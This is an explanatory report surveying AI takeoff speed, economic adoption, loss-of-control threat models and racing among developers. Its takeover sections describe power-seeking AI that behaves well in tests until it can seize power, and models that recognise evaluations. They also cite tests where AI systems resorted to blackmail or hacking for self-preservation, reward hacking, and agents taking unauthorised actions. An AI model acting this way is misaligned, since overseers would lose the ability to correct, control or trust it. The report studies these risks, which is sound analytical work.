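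It would also help to know whether AI's contribution grows from one model to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test for what it calls recursive gain, meaning that one AI helps to build the next, and the new one then needs less effort to achieve an advance of similar size. A company could give each new model the same amount of computing and record how much the model improves the training process. Shrinking gains would support the apple-picking account. Gains that grew over several generations, and appeared on tasks that are hard to check as well as on coding, would be strong evidence for a broad acceleration.

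Settling the dispute about experiments requires a different measurement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both. That would be easy, but doubling is too small a change to tell the two views apart. By the same formula as before, twice the labour raises output 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1, and no manager can estimate precisely enough to distinguish the two. A hundred times the labour raises output 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 10-fold if σ is 1. A company could test an increase that large with AI agents, though not by hiring people, if it gave some teams a hundred times as many agents, kept their computing for experiments fixed, and compared what the teams achieved.

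## How quickly capability would change the wider world

Even very fast software progress would at first change only what one company's computers can do. If a laboratory's AI worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients would still have to wait for somebody to make the drug, test it on people for long enough to see whether it worked, get a regulator's approval, build a factory and teach doctors when to prescribe it. AI might finish some of these steps in minutes, but others would take about as long as they do now.

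### The case for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In early 2025, the computing available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of equally good AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

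The paper says AI research effort would grow 600 times faster than human research effort, because it compares annual growth of 2,400 per cent with growth of 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years.

Growth like this is easy to miss until late. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort and AI supplies one. The total rises from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades. In their conservative case, training runs then stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.

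Progress would grow much less than effort. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and they find the easy ideas first. The paper uses a standard growth model in which technology improves each year at the rate

g = αS^λ / A^β,

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. With λ at 0.75, ten times as many researchers produce 5.6 times as much progress. With β at 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the progress that the same effort yields by a factor of about five. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25 per cent.

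Research effort must first rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Ten-million-fold growth far exceeds this, and in the model it produces more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

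The growth figures could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, because even one doubling a year gives a thousandfold increase in ten years. The conclusion depends much more on whether AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking, whether growth continues for years after that, and whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories and time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse address the shortage by splitting research into thinking, with a weight of 70 per cent, and physical work and equipment, with 30 per cent. If the physical part does not grow at all, the requirement rises to about 7,400-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold. (The text at one point compares this with ten-billion-fold growth in the conservative case, but fivefold growth for ten years gives only ten million.)

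That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can always replace missing equipment. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited thinking raises total research effort only 3.3-fold, which makes progress about 2.5 times faster. At 0.8, the ceiling on research effort is about 120-fold, well below 620. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another. In that model, ten-million-fold growth makes progress 13 times faster by the end of the decade, and about seven times faster on average. They acknowledge that the case is no longer clear under that model, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

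Their best answer is that physical experimentation would grow, because people who lost desk jobs could run experiments under AI direction, and robots could take over later. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments and reanalysing old data. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because mathematics, computer science and simulation would advance quickly. That may be true, but a century of progress in mathematics with none in medicine would change ordinary life much less than the phrase suggests.

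### Robots and factories

The paper predicts that an *industrial explosion* will follow, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Until now, adding machines without adding workers has brought diminishing returns. That limit would disappear if AI and robots could do almost all the work.

Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of all factories are doing so. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade. Robots could spread faster. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might replace five employees who each earn $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in a little over five months.

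These figures describe robots that do not exist yet; current ones are clumsy outside controlled settings. The return would also fall as robots multiplied, because competition among them would push down the price of their work. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that companies would want to build such robots quickly than evidence that output would keep doubling every few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

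### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, even if laboratories keep making rapid progress. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the route from a discovery to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Researchers invent language models, a company turns one into a code editor, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, software could become so personalised that programs are made for one person's needs.

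The first two stages can be quick. In the third, people have to learn what the product is good for. The fourth is the slowest, because organisations have to change how they work and legislators sometimes have to change the law. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam power came only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 2 per cent of national output and doubles its productivity, national output rises by only about 2 per cent. Larger gains required moving workers into factories, much as electricity later required new production lines.

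People who expect faster change reply that AGI, unlike a steam engine, could redesign a factory around itself. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that very capable systems would learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. Commercial and military rivalry would push organisations to let them do this. New companies could also build their operations around AI from the start, without having to retrain anyone.

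Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A lack of ideas is not what delays the modernisation of air traffic control, for example. In law, if both sides use AI to write ten times as many documents, the case may not end any sooner. They add that earlier technology has sped up many of the tasks AI does well, so the remaining delays are often due to regulation.

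The American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine gives some support to both sides. Officials held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Greater intelligence in the laboratory would not have shortened that notice period, but a government could have waived it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction because they want limits of this kind to exist, but a government that fears falling behind a rival may remove them.

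The normal-technology view is therefore most convincing for hospitals, courts and power grids, where many parties have to agree to a change, and less convincing where one organisation can act alone, as a software company or an army sometimes can. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's later findings at Anthropic make that judgement somewhat harder to defend.

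### How a small slow part limits the whole

The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. If a share s of a process runs m times faster and the rest does not change, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

times faster. If 90 per cent of a research process runs 100 times faster and 10 per cent does not, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 9.2. A ten-year project would take about 13 months, and the unchanged part would account for 12 of them. Making the fast part infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 10. If patient trials take up six of the ten years and AI speeds up only the other four, the whole project runs just 1.7 times faster.

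People can relieve some bottlenecks by moving workers to them. Suppose nine of a team's ten employees did the work that AI now does, and they can all help with the tenth employee's job. If that makes the job ten times faster, the whole process runs 53 times faster instead of 9.2. Extra workers can speed up preparing samples, but they would not shorten a five-year study of a drug's side effects.

Economists build the same idea into growth models by treating the economy as many tasks that are imperfect substitutes for one another. For example, a restaurant with free accounting still needs cooks. The table shows how much total output rises if AI makes some tasks 100 times more productive and workers don't switch tasks. The share of tasks affected is measured by what they cost before automation.

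| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 63-fold | 95-fold | 100-fold |

Two economists could agree that AI will automate 90 per cent of tasks and still forecast increases in economic output ranging from 1.8-fold to 63-fold. The smaller increase would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth if it took 50 years, and the larger would add about 50 if it took ten. Their forecasts can differ this much because of their assumptions about how easily some tasks can replace others and how fast organisations adopt AI. History offers little evidence about either in an economy where machines can do almost everything.

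The last column matters most for AGI. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, most of the gain comes from automating the final few per cent of them. Economists who expect some tasks to still need people will therefore forecast modest growth, while those who expect AI and robots to do everything will forecast explosive growth.

GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, tries to connect these economic assumptions to AI development. Sarma and colleagues explain that it combines a forecast of AI capabilities with a macroeconomic model of automation. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Output rises, and investors can put some of it into more computing. The model also includes the cost of expanding investment too quickly. It can show which assumptions produce explosive growth, but not whether they are right. In particular, its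 users still have to guess how much computing it would take to automate the last tasks.

When a sector becomes more productive, its share of the economy can also shrink. Farming became far more productive, but people did not want to eat hundreds of times as much food, so it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American output. If AI made legal documents almost free, they might likewise become a tiny part of the economy, and overall growth would depend more on whatever remained expensive.

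### What adoption and productivity figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor think ChatGPT's quick rise to 100 million users shows only that many people were curious. By their account, the service took about another year to reach 200 million. They separate deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what.

By that standard, use was still shallow in 2025. Narayanan reports that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in 3.5 per cent of work hours, it saves less than 1 per cent of all work time. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024.

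Some barriers to adoption disappear quickly once a company improves the product. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. It had been low largely because the menu for choosing a model was awkward, rather than because people were slow to change their habits.

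AI's effect on output depends on the task. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date.

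More code also does not mean proportionally more finished work. Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold, but METR estimates that the company's pace of improving its models only about doubled. By the bottleneck formula, if coding was half of the work and became eight times faster, the whole would run 1.8 times faster. Coding's share is a guess, so the close match may be luck.

Evidence on employment is weaker. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Companies did not yet have AI agents that could work for hours, so the study cannot show how such agents affect jobs now. Both sides would also expect small effects from the earlier chatbots, because companies usually have to spend on training and reorganisation before a general-purpose technology raises productivity, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*.

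All these figures describe tools that people had to fit into their own work. They are good evidence that access to a capable model does not quickly transform an office, and anyone who predicts that the next chatbot will do so should explain what has changed. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, which could take over whole jobs, including the work of reorganising the office. In the table, with an elasticity of 0.2, automating half of all tasks raises output by only a fifth, so extrapolating from today's effects could badly underestimate the effect of automating the rest.

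A more informative measure would be how long organisations take to rely on each new system for important work. If that delay shrinks as AI gets more capable, AGI could well spread much faster than electricity did. If approval and new procedures still delay even very capable agents by years, Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more plausible.

### Fast progress that outsiders do not see

Governments may struggle most if AI advances quickly in laboratories but the economy changes slowly, because the usual signs of a technological revolution would appear too late.

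Suppose a company builds AGI in January 2029 and keeps the best version for its own research. By December it might have far more capable systems, while most offices still use AI much as they did the year before and unemployment has not changed. An official who relied on economic statistics would see no emergency. But during those months someone would have to decide how to protect the system from theft, whether the company could continue training, and who could give the system orders. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene. But a developer that uses AI for its own research has already deployed it where it may matter most, even if it has no customers.

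Whether AI can advance much faster than the world adopts it depends partly on how much it needs real-world experience to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which research and practical use continually inform each other. If AI needs years of experience in hospitals and businesses to become generally capable, slow adoption will slow the laboratories too, and outsiders will have more warning. AI seems likely to need such experience for skills such as managing a hospital, but less likely to need it for coding and cyber-operations, where a computer can often check the result. A laboratory's AI could therefore gain some of the most dangerous abilities while it was still unremarkable at much of the work the public sees.

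MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such a sign could appear long before employment changes. Only the AI companies could measure it directly, so a government that wanted to use it would need access to their records before AI reached the threshold.

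## How humans could lose control to AI systems

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. AI systems might actively undermine attempts to control them, which could end in an AI takeover. People might also hand over control a little at a time, which is called gradual disempowerment.

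### How a takeover could happen

Developers train a modern AI system by automatically adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle customer service and rewards it for high ratings. The company wants satisfied customers, but the agent may learn to pursue the ratings themselves. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so the company can't tell from the scores which one the agent has learned. The difference appears only when the agent finds another way to get high ratings, such as editing the database that stores them.

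So far this is an ordinary fault that the company would fix. It becomes dangerous if the agent also gains from acquiring power. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to achieve once somebody switches the system off. This idea, known as *instrumental convergence*, applies only to systems that make plans and understand how power would help them succeed, but they need not hate people or value their own survival.

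*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares a power-seeking AI system to nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas the AI system would work against people's efforts to contain it.

The last step is that people fail to correct the system. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it. It might pass its tests, come into wider use, and seize power only when resistance is likely to fail. By then it might have copies on computers its developers do not control, or hospitals and power grids might depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would kill people.

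People would probably get some warning. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money, which could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. After nuclear accidents, for example, the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was sensible. But problems are harder to correct if the safe version of a system costs more or does less, because careful companies would then lose business to careless ones. A few careless companies might be enough to cause a loss of control.

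### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. In their view, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so most companies depend on people both to do the work and to buy what it produces. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers who obey, and citizens who mostly keep the law without being forced to.

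Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce goes on strike for a year, the government loses $40 billion, so it will probably negotiate. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government raises only $5 billion from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on AI companies. The same strike would cost it only $2.5 billion, so it would have much less reason to listen to the workers, even though the constitution has not changed.

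Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports the idea that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens, but it is weaker evidence that citizens would lose control entirely. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, although it had democratic institutions before it found oil and still taxes its workers.

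Competition would push companies and governments along this route. A firm that has people check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and military commanders face the same pressure. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement of human workers. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers has usually declined with them. If AI systems did most of the writing and persuading, such an ideology could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

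Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state just as the state was coming to depend less on them. People could become richer while losing influence. If their total spending tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of spending would fall to 3 per cent of what it had been, and companies would have little reason to organise production around what people wanted. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became unaffordable.

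Owning shares in AI companies might not let people keep their influence, because wealth does not guarantee it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case, however, power passed to other people rather than to AI systems.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, restrictive laws or a collapse in the consumer spending that ultimately pays for data centres. Any of these might halt AI progress while voters still had power. To prevent disempowerment, people would then have to use the pause to change the incentives, because otherwise the same pressures would return when growth resumed.

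### What each route assumes

A takeover is easier if takeoff is fast, because people see fewer small failures and have less time to respond to them. But Carlsmith does not assume a fast takeoff, and thinks misaligned systems could also gain power over a longer period. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden jump in capability, but it requires AI to spread through companies, armies and ministries, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay it. Slow adoption offers less protection against a takeover, which could begin inside one laboratory before AI had changed most workplaces much.

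Competition makes both routes more likely. A brief race could be enough to make one developer release a system it did not understand, but gradual disempowerment requires competitive pressure that lasts for years and affects most major powers, so that whoever keeps people in charge falls behind. Alignment also helps less with the gradual route, because every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked and the combined result could still be a society that almost nobody wanted.

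### Estimating the risk of a takeover

Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and outperforms the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
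| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
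| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent.

The third premise is narrower than the claim that alignment is hard, because it concerns only how a system behaves in situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith counts a system as safe if it would seek power only in situations it never meets. He gave the premise a probability of only 40 per cent because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems and companies to have good reasons not to release a system they did not trust. He also gave the fifth premise 40 per cent. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but still far from the end of human control.

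The result depends heavily on these two judgements. Raising both from 40 to 70 per cent brings the total to about 16 per cent, and lowering both to 20 per cent brings it to 1.3 per cent. The first premise matters less. AI's rapid progress since 2021 might justify raising it from 65 to 95 per cent, but that would bring the total only to 7.5 per cent.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises to 57 per cent each would be enough to produce that change, so fairly modest changes to the premises can double the overall estimate.

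### Problems with multiplying probabilities

The multiplication is valid if each probability really does assume that the earlier premises are true. People find this difficult. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. If alignment is hard, each has an 80 per cent chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3 per cent. The correct answer is

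0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 per cent. The error arises because the first few failures are themselves evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later failures more likely.

Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the final probability without good reason. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90 per cent likely. If they give 90 per cent to each of six near-certainties, the product is 53 per cent, and with twenty it is 12 per cent. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer steps is also risky, because one broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

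In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. One could instead ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, researchers might have to solve alignment in time, every leading developer might have to use the solution, careless groups might have to stay far behind, and these conditions might have to last. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the others, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. The other 59 per cent is not a forecast of catastrophe, because people might avoid catastrophe without meeting every condition. But the example shows how much the choice of question can affect an estimate.

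Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so it leaves out other paths to catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that does not fit those premises, but he does not count catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can give readers a false sense of security, because it excludes some dangers from the estimate without making them less likely. For example, if there were a 5 per cent chance of a takeover and, failing that, a 5 per cent chance of permanent gradual disempowerment, the chance of one or the other would be nearly 10 per cent.

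For these reasons, Carlsmith's list is more useful than his overall estimate. Two people who disagree about the estimate can use the list to find out whether they disagree about alignment, what companies will release, or whether people could recover.

### Mapping how the premises depend on each other

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) replaces the single chain with a map, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node is a question, such as how fast takeoff will be. An arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first question should change the probabilities of the possible answers to the second. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the outcomes change.

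*Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence* explains the part of the map that deals with catastrophe. AI ends up misaligned if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, nobody has aligned it beforehand, and people cannot correct it as they go. Correction depends on whether the AI resists changes, whether it hides its behaviour, and how quickly it improves. A fast takeoff therefore makes correction harder, and it also makes it more likely that one project will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Someone who estimates these two risks separately and multiplies the results could easily miss that both depend on takeoff speed.

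The map also includes catastrophes in which no single project gains such a lead. In one, many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want until the damage is irreversible. In another, misaligned systems throughout the economy seek influence and together take power from people. Both require misaligned AI and are more likely if society has become too dependent on AI to switch it off. Catastrophe is also possible without misalignment, if people use obedient AI to compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value. Carlsmith's calculation leaves out this last possibility, which is close to the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

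Adding connections to a model increases the evidence it needs. If a yes-or-no question depends on five others, a full description needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and nobody has data for most of them. The failure-modes model also makes outcomes more clear-cut than its creators think they are. It leaves out the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control, and the possibility that some AI systems are aligned and others are not. These omissions matter a good deal because aligned systems might be people's best defence against the rest.

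### The case for very high risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They think training produces goals only loosely related to what developers reward, and they compare it to evolution. People evolved to enjoy sweetness because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but now they buy sweeteners that contain almost none. This would have been hard to predict from the original selection pressure. A superintelligence might likewise end up with goals that have little to do with its training and do not require people.

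A superintelligence would not need to be hostile to cause people's deaths. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, gives an example that people who hold this view often have in mind, in which a superintelligence covers the Earth with data centres and energy infrastructure. People would die because it had taken the resources they needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers would get only one real attempt at controlling an AI capable of taking over. Beforehand, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do so. The first system strong enough to succeed would also be the first to face a real choice about whether to take over, and if the methods failed then, nobody would be left to improve them.

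Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95 per cent, according to Amadori and colleagues. Reaching 95 per cent with Carlsmith's last five premises would require giving them about 99 per cent each on average, which looks extraordinarily confident. But Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept splitting the risk into these premises. They think nearly every path from superintelligence leads to the same outcome, just as an amateur playing against the best chess program would lose with nearly any sequence of moves.

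The argument about having one attempt is strong if capability jumps sharply, but weaker if each system is only slightly more capable than one people have already studied and the older systems can help monitor the new one. The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because developers can inspect a system during training and change how they train it, whereas nobody was watching human evolution and correcting it. The remaining danger is that a system might behave well throughout this process because it is still too weak to do otherwise.

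### The case for low risk

People who think the risk is low can reject the argument at several points. For example, AI may do most useful work without becoming the kind of agent that seeks power, which would make Carlsmith's second premise false. A hospital could use one program to read scans, another to schedule operations and a third to order supplies, without any of them making long-term plans.

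Even if companies build planning agents, training may remove most of the dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it could help a lot if developers strongly select against any power-seeking they observe. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid a system that steals from its users, and courts and regulators would add legal ones.

Finally, a system that did seek power would face resistance from governments, companies and other AI systems, which would all have something to lose. Two misaligned systems with different goals might not cooperate, and one might expose the other. If someone finds these points convincing, gives Carlsmith's third and fifth premises 10 per cent each and keeps his other estimates, the overall probability is 0.3 per cent.

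Amadori and colleagues describe a broader group of experts who expect AI to replace people in many jobs without causing human extinction or overturning the basic structure of the economy and world politics. These experts also generally expect slower progress, which they think would give people decades to find and fix faults, much as people made aircraft safer by investigating crashes.

This case's weakest assumption is that failures will be visible. If developers select against the power-seeking they see, a system could learn to hide it. Commercial pressure can also increase the risk, since companies gain from agents that act on their own for days, and such agents are much closer to what Carlsmith describes than a program that reads scans. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because most people were not on the plane, but losing control to AI could affect everyone.

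Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether lessons from systems too weak to take over will still hold for systems strong enough to do so. Neither side can test this before such systems exist. The evidence falls well short of justifying a probability of losing control above 95 per cent or below 1 per cent. The higher estimate requires knowing that no adequate way to prevent it will be found in time, while the lower one requires trusting methods that nobody has yet tried on such a system.

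### What the evidence on alignment covers

Researchers can check whether today's systems have the properties that the takeover argument needs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises and listed *situational awareness* among the preconditions, meaning that a system can identify itself as an AI and tell whether it is in training or in use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds emerging evidence for strategic deception and for *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It finds the evidence for situational awareness much more contested. The review rates the overall support as weak, but attributes this to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

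Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems resorted to hacking or blackmail to preserve themselves. Researchers designed these situations to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The Singapore Consensus similarly distinguishes what a system is able to do from how often and why it does it. Citing the International AI Safety Report, it concludes that evidence for the relevant abilities is growing, but that current systems are still not capable enough for a loss of control.

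Good test results are also hard to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day if it performs a million tasks daily. If the model recognises nine in ten of the tests and behaves better in those, only 300 tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognises them all, the developer learns almost nothing about how it behaves in real use.

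The same limit applies to *system cards*, the reports that companies publish with new models, where they rely on such tests. A good result in a 2026 system card is evidence about that model under the conditions its developer tried. It is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, or about the same model after customers have connected it to their email, bank accounts and other agents.

Real incidents avoid some of these problems because nobody staged the misbehaviour. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions, some of which affected outside organisations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides such events into three levels of increasing severity: *deviation*, *bounded* loss of control and *strict* loss of control. Deviations cause some harm or inconvenience but are too minor or brief to count as national-level events. The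 2026 incidents seem to be deviations, since people found out and intervened. They make it harder to argue that AI agents will stay within their instructions. But these agents were not capable enough to prevent people from stopping them, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether people could stop more capable agents.

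## Rivalry between developers and states, and how a lead becomes power

A developer that expects a rival to release a powerful system next month has a reason to skip some of its tests. Governments face similar pressure, and they may have more at stake, because the first state to control a superintelligence might be able to overpower all the others. The danger of this rivalry depends on how much the competitors think they would gain by being first, and on whether a lead in AI would actually give them lasting power.

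### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

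Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

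se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

as long as this is below 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for other cases, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
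|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals raise the risk here because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by gambling. Less hostility between teams lowers the risk, because a team that could accept a rival's victory has less reason to gamble.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake it. When e is 1, the leader's chance of causing a disaster rises from 40 per cent with a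 lead of 0.6 to 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1, which supports Bostrom's case for a long lead.

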